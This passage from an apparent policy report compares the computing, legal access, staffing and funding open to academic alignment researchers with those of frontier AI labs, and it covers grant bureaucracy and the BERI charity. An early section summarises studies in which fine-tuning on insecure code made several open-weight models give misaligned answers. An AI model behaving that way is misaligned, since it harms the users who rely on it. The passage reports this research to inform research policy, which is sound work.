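A company could use the NDIF approach to build the kind of research API described in the previous section. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, written by the project's developers, presents the approach as a middle ground between open and closed models, but the software alone would not stop users from reconstructing the weights.

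### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

The results of attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment depend heavily on the choice of model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, comparing versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code, and repeated the comparison with a second random seed. The table gives the difference in alignment score for five of the models. A positive number means the insecure code made the model behave worse.

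| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.35 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

Only the first two of the 12 models showed the effect with both seeds. Neither would fit at 16-bit precision on the four A100s that a well-equipped academic group might have. A student working with an 8-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the effect did not exist.

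Two models from the same developer can also behave differently. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B did not show the effect that Betley and colleagues had found in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, and the length of the training may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which reviews several replications, notes that stopping the training early removed the effect in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

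The size of an effect is even less likely to carry over. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers from GPT-4o about 20 percent of the time on a chosen set of questions. The same review describes Dickson's 2025 study of open models, which found a rate well under 1 percent, though this was about ten times the rate before training. The studies did not use identical tests, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

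Remedies also need testing on each model. One way to prevent a bad behaviour is to ask for it openly in the training prompts, so that the model does not learn to produce it unasked. According to the review, this method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behaviour in experiments by Wichers and colleagues (2025).

Good experimental practice can also push researchers away from the models that matter most. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) chose its main models by a rule set in advance, which prevents researchers from picking models for their results. It excluded "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, because the same fine-tuning method changes them differently. This made the comparison cleaner, but for Meta and Mistral it meant testing a less capable model than the company's flagship. All eight models had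 between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters.

This evidence concerns one phenomenon, but it suggests some rules of thumb. A failure that appears in several families of open models, and gets stronger as they get larger, probably occurs in closed models too. If it shows up in ordinary conversation, researchers can check through an API. The absence of a failure in small models is weak evidence that large ones lack it. A percentage measured on an open model may not apply to Claude or GPT. Claims about internal mechanisms are the hardest to extend to closed models, because outsiders can test the behaviour those claims predict but cannot look for the mechanism.

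### Legal protection and rights of access

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a safe harbour for good-faith research. A company would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing its models responsibly and disclosing the flaws they find. According to Stanford HAI's summary, their review of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protection. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that Congress, which already encourages companies to protect security research, should protect this work too.

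HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for others, turned the idea into a standard agreement in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of use, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic among its customers but does not say that Anthropic has adopted the agreement.

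CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no frontier lab that has adopted the framework. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. The US Department of Justice stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law in 2022, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the policy may not cover all AI research.

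A safe harbour protects people who use the access they already have, but it would not give a professor the weights, an unreleased model or even an API account. Researchers would need a right of access to get those, and so far the law provides only a partial one.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, allowing the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A professor could be appointed, but the Commission would choose the questions.

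The Act's code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to sue evaluators who follow certain rules. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes a further promise not to store or analyse evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. On paper, these terms are better than anything in the companies' public research programmes. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, so an academic who applies has no right to access. The access is also for assessing severe risks, and the code exempts models that a company can show are as safe as ones already assessed.

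American state laws do less for researchers. The best-known ones on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As passed, neither gives university researchers a right to use a company's models.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks those services create. This right does not cover the weights or training data of an AI model.

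### Dependence on company goodwill

Outsiders have no legal right to more than a public account, so those who want more have to stay on good terms with the company they are studying. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some people who test models before release had only days for work that used to get weeks. Testers often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers have to stay on the companies' "good side", and thought the short windows and limited access followed from the arrangement being voluntary.

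Testers also face technical problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists model updates that invalidate earlier results and errors that appear only after hours of testing. It also mentions providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model when demand is high, without telling anyone. A tester who doesn't notice the switch could report that a model is less dangerous than it is.

Axios mostly quoted people from nonprofits and companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and the testing firm EquiStamp. None spoke for a university group, so the report is only indirect evidence about academics. A professor who studies a public model through a paid account depends less on the developer's goodwill than a pre-release tester does, and one who works on downloaded weights barely depends on it.

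Professors who depend on a company for access are probably in a weaker position than pre-release testers. A pre-release test gives the company a warning about problems and an outside opinion to publish. The company gets less from a doctoral project that may take three years and end with an embarrassing paper. None of these sources documents a company withdrawing a professor's access because of an unwelcome finding, but fear of losing access could still lead researchers to avoid questions that might produce one.

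Paying customers can also lose access. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, complaining that Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable had cut off access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Anthropic gave way after a public outcry that included several prominent researchers. A student whose account triggers a filter would have to rely on an appeal form instead.

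## Engineers, pay and spending on AI agents

Even with a model's weights and enough GPUs, a research group needs people who can get experiments running and keep them running. Frontier labs employ research engineers to do this. In university groups, doctoral students usually do this work, and they learn it as they go and leave after a few years.

### What research engineers do

Much of an alignment project is ordinary software work. In the honesty experiment from earlier sections, someone first has to build a data pipeline, the set of programs that collects the training text, removes duplicates, converts it to tokens and feeds it to the GPUs in the right proportions. Mistakes in the pipeline can be hard to notice. If it repeats the added documents ten times, the model still trains normally, but it has trained on those documents far more often than the paper will report.

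The training code then has to divide the work between GPUs and regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume after a crash. Somebody also has to watch the run, which can last for weeks. If a GPU fails on a Friday evening and nobody restarts the job until Monday morning, the student loses about two and a half days. The evaluation system puts both copies of the model through thousands of test conversations and grades the answers. It needs the same care, because a faulty grader can show a difference between the copies that doesn't exist.

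OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar chain of work at a frontier lab. Its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge successful ideas into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. Researchers can get help through an internal channel for technical questions, and several teams held office hours for people with broken experiments.

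The nearest thing a doctoral student has to an engineer is often an older student in the same group, who may be about to graduate. When that student leaves, the next one inherits code that perhaps nobody still in the group fully understands. Inexperience also wastes computing time, since poorly chosen training settings can easily double the length of a run.

Some universities employ research software engineers to do this work. Grants often pay for these posts, so a job can end when a project does. Academic promotion depends mostly on papers, so building a reliable training system that six students use for their theses may do little for the builder's career. In the Nature essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that universities should count maintaining public software towards tenure and promotion.

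### The pay gap

The most detailed pay figures cover researchers, not engineers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published papers to American payroll records to find the earnings and employers of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It counted someone as an AI researcher if most of their papers were in AI or a neighbouring field such as computer vision, so an engineer who had never published would not appear.

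The table gives annual earnings in 2015 dollars.

| Group | Universities | Industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, average, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 | 1.5 |
| Men, average, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 | 1.7 |
| Top 1 percent, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 | 2.0 |
| Top 1 percent, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million | 4.9 |

Few alignment researchers would ever have earned the top pay figures that get most of the attention. For an ordinary researcher, industry paid roughly one and a half times as much as universities. That ratio slightly overstates the gap because the academic averages include some doctoral students and part-time teachers. Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who left for industry with similar people who moved between universities. Three years later, the pay of those who left had risen 63 percent relative to the others. Among scientists in all fields, the gain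 was 23 percent.

These data probably understate what frontier labs pay now. "Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. The records exclude the value of unexercised stock options and end before the release of ChatGPT. Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, but that is very weak evidence of what an engineer who maintains an evaluation system earns.

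Universities can offer some things that companies often can't, such as the freedom to publish. According to Sanders and Schneier, industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. If the same discount applied to a move into a university, the average man in the table would accept about $126,000 instead of $158,000. That is still a third more than universities paid, so on these figures the freedom to publish makes up only part of the difference.

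### Who moves to industry

Among the researchers Akcigit and colleagues tracked, the share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. In the early 2020s, about 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers left for industry each year, up from 2.2 percent around 2010. About 70 percent of those who moved remained in industry over the next five years.

Younger researchers leave much more often. For those under 40, the annual rate rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. If it stayed at 6.6 percent, 29 percent of a group of young researchers would leave within five years, about the length of a doctorate. The total includes students who finished their degrees and took a job, as well as professors who resigned, because anyone who had published a paper and was on a university's payroll could count. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which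 found that 70.7 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2022 and 20 percent stayed in academia. In 2011 the two shares had been almost equal.

Sanders and Schneier wrote that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. They took this figure from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Roman Jurowetzki, Daniel Hain, Kevin Wirtz and Stefano Bianchini, which used OpenAlex, a public database of academic papers.

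The number is a model's prediction for two types of researcher. An earlier paper, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), used a survival regression, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Applied to careers, it estimates how likely a researcher still in academia is to leave in the next period, given characteristics such as citations and field. Such a model can compare any two profiles, including ones from opposite ends of the range.

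The 100-to-1 ratio needs several qualifications:

- It changes two things at once, career stage and citations, so it does not mean that young researchers in general are 100 times more likely to leave, or that highly cited ones are.
- A ratio is not a rate. No group can have more than a 100 percent chance of leaving, so the veterans' chance must have been 1 percent or less. If it was 0.1 percent, the young stars' chance was 10 percent.
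- Researchers who work from papers usually notice a move only when someone publishes from a new address. Akcigit and colleagues found that people who go to industry publish about 64 percent fewer papers, so many leavers disappear from such data.
- The data stop in 2021. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of the literature, describes them as 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers from 2000 onwards. Sanders and Schneier mention nearly seven million papers, perhaps counting the larger set from which the AI papers came.

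The third point may have inflated the ratio. A famous researcher hired by a company's research division is likely to keep publishing and so be counted as a mover, while an average one who joins a product team may never publish again. The payroll data suggest this happened, since a ten-year veteran is typically in their thirties and Americans under 40 left at 6.6 percent a year, well above the 1 percent maximum that the ratio implies for average veterans. Part of that difference could also arise because OpenAlex covers other countries and the payroll records don't. The direction of the finding is believable, but the factor of 100 is not a sound basis for estimating how many people a department will lose.

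Sanders and Schneier cite the figure while discussing worries about a brain drain since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but the figure's data end in 2021.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found stronger evidence that success draws people away from universities. They compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. For a professor, this means that a student's first major paper, the point at which years of training begin to show results, also makes the student easier for companies to find. Women who were students or postdocs were more likely to get a tenure-track job after a publication, while the shift towards top firms was stronger among men.

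### Recent departures in safety research

More recent evidence is mainly names and rough counts. Four leading AI companies employed at least 80 current or former professors by July 2026, according to a rough tally in The Atlantic cited by 爱范儿. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, lists several who moved that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July. They had co-written the prize-winning test of GPT models' trustworthiness that the Center for AI Safety's cluster supported.

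Theorists also leave, although their work needs hardly any of the labs' hardware. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. By contrast, Anca Dragan of Berkeley said she joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿.

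These people are all still doing research, and a professor who joins a lab's safety team may well get more alignment work done there. But universities lose the professor's teaching and supervision, and the public loses some of the results. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year because researchers move to top firms. Some of the lost research would have helped other academics directly. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

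### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

Labs now supplement their staff with AI agents, which write code, start experiments and look for the cause of crashes. Anyone who can pay for the tokens can use such agents. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI output a day, priced at the rates the company charges customers, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median at $14 a day in late March. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

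OpenAI also totalled its agents' running time, counting every eight hours as one agent-workday. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* gives this as 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), a Fortune report, described the agents as producing more than three days of research output for each human day. But an agent that runs for eight hours and makes no progress adds as much to the total as one that finishes a useful experiment. OpenAI warns that its metrics don't translate directly into progress. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of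 what the agents wrote.

As The Rundown AI points out, OpenAI based the dollar figures on its public prices and has not disclosed what it pays to run the models internally. This hardly matters for comparing labs with universities, because a professor would have to pay the public price for the same amount of work. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for its alignment staff.

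Subject to those limits, a researcher who uses $600 worth of AI labour a day for 250 working days uses $150,000 worth a year. The US National Institutes of Health set its starting stipend for postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000 for fiscal 2025, so $150,000 would cover almost two and a half stipends, before benefits and overheads. Akcigit and colleagues found that academic AI researchers earned $87,000 on average in 2021, without adjusting for inflation. At the 90th percentile, a year's use comes to $1.75 million, more than many professors could spend on their whole group.

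The usual $1,000 credit award for outside safety researchers would last less than two days at the median OpenAI researcher's rate of spending, and a little over an hour at the 90th percentile. A professor and four students who each spent at the median rate would need $750,000 a year. The flat-rate subscriptions described in the previous section should buy more usage than credits because academics don't pay for each token, but the subscriptions have usage limits.

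University groups don't need to match this spending to do good work. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for tokens out of a grant, so they can have several agents try the same task and discard most of the results. Researchers on a budget would choose more carefully which agents to run, and might get much of the benefit from the first $50 a day. Nobody has published figures showing how quickly the benefit shrinks as spending rises.

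### How far open-weight models narrow the gap

Academics can also use cheaper agents. The CUNY AI Lab, which supplies AI tools to the City University of New York, compared public prices in July 2026. Closed flagship models cost $12 to $30 per million output tokens, while the open-weight models the lab offered cost $0.87 to $4.40. The table applies those prices to the median OpenAI researcher's yearly use, with GPT-5.5 as the starting point. It also gives each model's score on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software.

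| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of a year's work | SWE-bench Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $30.00 | $150,000 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $125,000 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | $12.00 | $60,000 | 54.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $22,000 | 62.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | $3.49 | $17,450 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.87 | $4,350 | 55.4 |

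On these numbers, a student could save 85 percent by replacing GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, which is slightly better at programming. DeepSeek V4 Pro would save 97 percent but score about three points lower. An agent used as much as the median OpenAI researcher's would cost $4,350 a year, less than many groups spend on conference travel.

The real saving is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens for a job and that input prices vary in line with output prices. A weaker model may need more attempts and more supervision, and the student's time is scarce. The test scores come from developers and benchmark sites, and the CUNY AI Lab notes that no benchmark yet measures usefulness across the whole range of a university's work. The closed models have also improved since July, with stronger releases from Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn, so a student who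 chooses the cheapest option today gives up more performance than the table shows.

AI prices can also rise while a group's grant stays fixed. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that the cost per token has fallen, but companies' total spending on AI has risen because they use so much more of it. The article attributes the low prices partly to fierce competition between labs that were still losing money, so a professor who builds a project around cheap tokens is relying on that competition to continue. Open weights give some protection because many providers can sell the same model. The CUNY AI Lab buys access through three services and can change providers without changing models, which helps it serve a university of about 225,000 students on a fixed budget.

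Cheap open models reduce costs only when AI is assisting with the research, not when a proprietary model is being studied. A student who wants to know whether Claude deceives its users has to run the experiment on Claude and pay Anthropic's price, whichever agent wrote the code. Open models are also useful as assistants in safety work because a group that controls its own model won't have a request to build a test blocked by a company's filter that misclassifies it as an attack.

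Agents may help universities most with the engineering described at the start of this section. OpenAI's staff say informally that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Attendance at the office hours fell during 2026, one team stopped holding them, and fewer people posted in the main help channel. Those researchers already had expert colleagues to ask, so a student who has none should gain more from a competent agent, at least on tasks where success is easy to check. For example, an agent can find the fastest training settings by timing each combination.

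The gain from using agents is less certain when mistakes are hard to notice. An agent that repairs a crashed run might also change how the pipeline samples the data, and an inexperienced student could easily miss the change. Researchers at OpenAI have colleagues nearby who know what the code is supposed to do. Agents therefore reduce a university group's need for engineers, but they probably make it more valuable to have one who can check the agents' work.

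### Sharing engineers between groups

Few alignment groups can afford a full-time engineer, but several could share one. If a university hired three engineers for 15 groups, each group would get a day of expert help a week. The engineers would maintain one training system and one evaluation system for all the groups, instead of each group maintaining its own, and both systems would stay in use when students left. A shared team could also offer engineers permanent jobs with senior colleagues and some prospect of promotion, which a single grant can't.

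Shared engineers may not be available when a group needs them. If a run crashes on Tuesday, the group can't wait until its allotted Friday for help, and all the groups will want help in the weeks before the same conference deadline. Shared engineers are therefore best suited to building tools that students can use alone. The National Deep Inference Fabric already works this way.

Pooling can also work on a much larger scale. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released its code, weights, training data and development process. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models academics typically train. Sanders and Schneier point to it as an alternative to bidding for star researchers. Apertus is particularly useful for alignment research because outsiders can trace a behaviour back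 to the training data, which they cannot do with Claude or GPT. However, building it took three institutions and a national supercomputer, so the approach suits countries more than individual departments.

Joint appointments, which let one person work at a university and a company at the same time, have become somewhat more common. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. The true figures are higher because payroll records miss most consulting. A professor with a joint appointment gains a second salary and perhaps access to a lab's engineers and GPUs. The professor's students gain much less, since they don't work for the company and may not be allowed to hear about their supervisor's work there.

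Professors who go on leave to an AI lab are supposed to learn from industry and bring that knowledge back to their students, Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information. But he expects that most colleagues now on leave at AI labs won't return, because it is very hard to give up a company's resources for a group of students with little equipment. A university that agrees to a joint post or a period of leave may therefore only delay a resignation, unless it can improve the conditions the professor would return to.

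Higher salaries for a few professors would do little about this. Sanders and Schneier recommend limiting the growth of pay for well-known professors and raising pay for doctoral students and postdocs. In alignment research, the case for this is practical as well as ethical, because doctoral students and postdocs keep the experiments running. Frontier labs could still outbid the university, but better pay could persuade some students and postdocs to stay for another year or two, long enough to finish a project and teach the next student how the code works. Universities that can't pay engineers enough under their own salary rules can sometimes have a charity employ them instead.

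## University administration and the charities that work around it

When a professor in the United States wins a research grant, the money normally goes to the university, which controls how the professor spends it. The professor has to follow both the funder's rules and the university's, and either set can delay the work. Universities elsewhere have similar procedures, but the figures below are American.

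| Step | What can delay it | Why the step exists |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Preparing a budget and data plan, then getting the university to sign off | The university is legally responsible for what the proposal promises |
| Review | Finding outside experts and waiting for their opinions | Public money should go to the best proposals |
| Award | Checks on contract terms, conflicts of interest and research ethics | To protect people who take part in experiments, and to keep private interests from shaping results |
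| Overhead charge | Disputes over which costs the grant may cover | Someone has to pay for buildings, networks and administrators |
| Hiring | Approving the salary and advertising the job | Outsiders get a chance to apply, and people doing the same work get similar pay |
| Purchasing | Getting several quotes and reviewing contracts | To prevent waste, favouritism and leaks of confidential data |
| Reporting | Progress reports, receipts and records of staff time | The funder can check that it got what it paid for |

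### Waiting for a decision

The best figures on delay measure how long the funder takes to decide. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives the average time from submitting a proposal to hearing the result as 5.87 months in fiscal 2024 and 6.49 months in fiscal 2025. The agency's target for 2026 is six months. These averages cover every field that NSF funds and exclude the time spent writing a proposal.

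If a professor had applied on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, to study that model, the average wait in 2025 suggests a decision would arrive around Christmas, six weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2. The professor could instead propose a method that works on any model, but reviewers would then have a vaguer plan to judge.

Outside reviewers protect applicants from the preferences of a single official, but they take time to find. According to McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, the NSF cut its usual minimum in December 2025 from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, and in some cases only one of them has to come from outside the agency. The change was meant to reduce staff workload. With fewer reviewers, each opinion counts for more, which is a risk for alignment proposals that one expert may find urgent and another speculative.

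Most NSF applicants wait six months and are then rejected. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF's funding rate fell from 26 percent to 19 percent in fiscal 2025. The number of new grants fell by about 20 percent, although total funding held steady. Monmouth University puts the counts at 8,377 new awards from 43,532 proposals. If every proposal had the same chance, a researcher would need to write about five to win one grant, up from about four the year before. The drop in grants alone would have lowered the rate only to about 21 percent, so the NSF probably also received more proposals.

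The NSF awarded fewer grants on a level budget mainly because it changed how it pays them. Briefly's *Science*, a digest of an analysis by the journal Science, reports that the agency cut new continuing grants, which it pays in yearly instalments, from 2,600 to 1,100. It also paid some existing grants in advance. A five-year grant of $500,000 takes $100,000 from the first year's budget if paid in instalments, but the whole $500,000 if paid at once. One employee told Science that the agency wanted to reduce its future commitments in case the president's proposed budget cut went through. Paying upfront makes funding more secure for researchers who win grants, but leaves money for fewer grants.

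Fiscal 2026 was worse. In August, 文 (2026) reported in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese account of a Nature report, that the NSF was expected to make about 6,100 new grants, 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. The NSF had moved $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget into a central account, and an employee said most of that was for a programme on major research challenges in areas such as advanced materials and AI. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the agency was still more than a billion dollars behind on grants nine days before the fiscal year ended.

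None of these figures separates alignment from other research. Some alignment groups may benefit from the new programme, but an NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on larger and longer projects, which will probably make it harder for a professor with a small group to get funding for an unusual idea.

Short deadlines also favour large groups. In March 2026, the Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. Allen and Taufer point out that a university can respond that quickly only if it already has a team, partners and administrators who know how to prepare a bid.

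### The dispute over overhead

Part of a federal grant pays for overhead, or indirect costs, which includes building maintenance, IT and administrative staff. Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the government, set as a percentage of a project's eligible direct costs. At a 50 percent rate, a university receives up to 50 cents on top of each dollar of direct costs (Zhang, 2026, *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*). Some universities have rates of 60 percent or more, and any university may use a minimum rate of 15 percent.

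Overhead can distort how academics buy computing, because universities usually charge it on cloud rental but not on large equipment purchases. At a 60 percent rate, the $19,000 of GPU time for the honesty experiment would use up $30,400 of a grant, whereas a $19,000 A100 would use up only $19,000. The university would still have to power, cool and maintain the A100, so buying it moves some of the cost to another budget.

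In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15 percent of a grant's eligible costs for overhead. The National Science Foundation and the Departments of Energy and Defense announced the same limit. On a grant with $1 million in eligible costs, a university with a 60 percent overhead rate would have received $150,000 for overhead instead of $600,000.

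Courts blocked all four caps. An appeals court ruled against the NIH in January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *First Circuit Affirms a Lower Court Decision* (2026). The government then did not take the case to the Supreme Court and dropped its appeals in the other three, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Universities have kept their negotiated rates, although the president's latest budget request still includes the 15 percent cap.

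The argument has since moved to a much broader rule that the White House budget office proposed in May 2026. The rule would leave the negotiated rates alone but tell agencies to prefer applicants with lower rates when all else is equal. It would also give political appointees more power over who gets grants. COGR, AAU and APLU's *OMB Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance* (2026), a briefing from three university associations, lists other changes:

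- Grants could pay for conferences only if the agency expressly approved.
- Most publication fees would also need advance approval.
- An agency could end a grant because its priorities had changed, and the university could not appeal.

The limit on conferences would hurt AI researchers more than most, because they publish much of their work at conferences. ACE's *White House Proposal Signals Major Shift for U.S. Research Enterprise* notes that universities would also have to justify every withdrawal of grant money line by line.

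The budget office received at least 164,000 comments on the proposal, and Congress has delayed the final rule until at least mid-December 2026. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that the NSF has meanwhile proposed a similar rule. More than 100 organisations have complained to Congress that agencies are getting round the delay.

Some critics of the proposal are also unhappy with the current system. The Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026) concedes that federal science has convoluted procedures and slow, risk-averse review. University and research associations want to replace the present overhead system with FAIR, which would account more precisely for an institution's research costs. The budget office has warned that FAIR might increase payments to large organisations without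 simplifying the system.

Cutting the overhead rate alone would not make a university faster. The government already caps what it reimburses for administration, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. If the university can't cover a shortfall, professors have to do more of the administrative work themselves.

### Hiring, purchasing and paperwork

To hire a research engineer, a professor typically needs the personnel office to approve a job description and a salary, and then has to advertise the post. Salary bands help the university treat staff fairly, but they prevent a professor from matching a company's offer.

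Universities rarely publish how long hiring takes. The NSF, a federal agency, took an average of 123 days to hire someone in fiscal 2025 and has a target of 80 days for 2026. Universities may be faster or slower, but few engineers with another offer would wait four months.

Purchasing rules make the most sense for large contracts. If a group wants to put confidential data on a rented server, a security officer should probably read the contract first. But a student who wants $300 of API credits from a company the university has never paid may have to go through much of the same process. If a new model comes out in the meantime, the delay may be a bigger problem for the student than the price of the credits.

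Ethics review can also delay alignment projects that involve human subjects, such as a test of whether volunteers can tell that a model is lying. The volunteers may need protection from distressing material, and they should know how the researchers will use their answers. A project that only tests whether one model deceives another does not need this review.

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which universities and federal agencies work together to reduce paperwork, asked academics with federal grants how much of their research time went to administrative and related requirements. The answer was 42.3 percent in both 2006 and 2012, according to the National Academies presentation. In the 2018 round, the figure at Virginia Commonwealth University was 44.6 percent, which VCU (2020) described as comparable to the result for all respondents. At that rate, a professor with 20 hours a week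 for federally funded research would spend about nine of them on these requirements.

These are the academics' own estimates, and not all of those hours are wasted, since funders have good reason to ask for progress reports. Still, the share did not fall in 12 years, so efforts to cut paperwork at best kept up with new demands. The burden was lighter in physics and mathematics than in other fields, which may help some alignment theorists. Nobody appears to have asked frontier lab researchers the same question. They also have paperwork, such as security reviews and internal requests, so the gap must be smaller than 44.6 percent of a working week.

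### How BERI gets round the university

A charity can avoid most of a university's hiring and purchasing steps by spending its money on a research group's behalf instead of giving it to the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which Andrew Critch founded in 2017, does this for academics who work on reducing risks to humanity's survival. Groups that BERI accepts can ask for help such as equipment, software, travel, food, an Uber account or a programmer. BERI buys the item or hires the person itself and charges the group nothing.

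In a funding request, BERI (2017) explained why it could move faster than a university. The executive director vetted each task by asking how much it would help and whether somebody else could do it. BERI could then try out several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before offering one a longer job. It also had few restrictions on what it could pay for.

BERI still has to follow employment and charity law. It also can't free a professor from the conditions of an NSF grant, because the federal rules would apply to the money even if BERI spent it. Researchers therefore need a donor as well as a charity. BERI also doesn't shorten the six-month wait for a federal decision.

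### BERI's work with CHAI

BERI's first main partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2017, CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside business hours, when university staff were not available to help set up, so BERI hired an event coordinator to do it.

BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while the centre tried to hire its own contractor through the university. Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained the website until then. BERI's developer usually made changes the same day, and Milli reported having more time to learn about AI safety.

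In July 2017, Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $403,890 to BERI. BERI's budget allotted about $241,000 of this to contractors who would work with CHAI over 18 months, and the rest to BERI's core operations. Open Philanthropy explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that it recommended the grant because of its impression that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support.

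The first role on BERI's list for CHAI was a machine learning engineer, who would reproduce published results, implement theoretical algorithms and prepare CHAI's software for public release. BERI argued that this work does little for a young academic's career but can help a contractor who wants a job in industry. The list also included a Python developer, an illustrator and someone to format papers.

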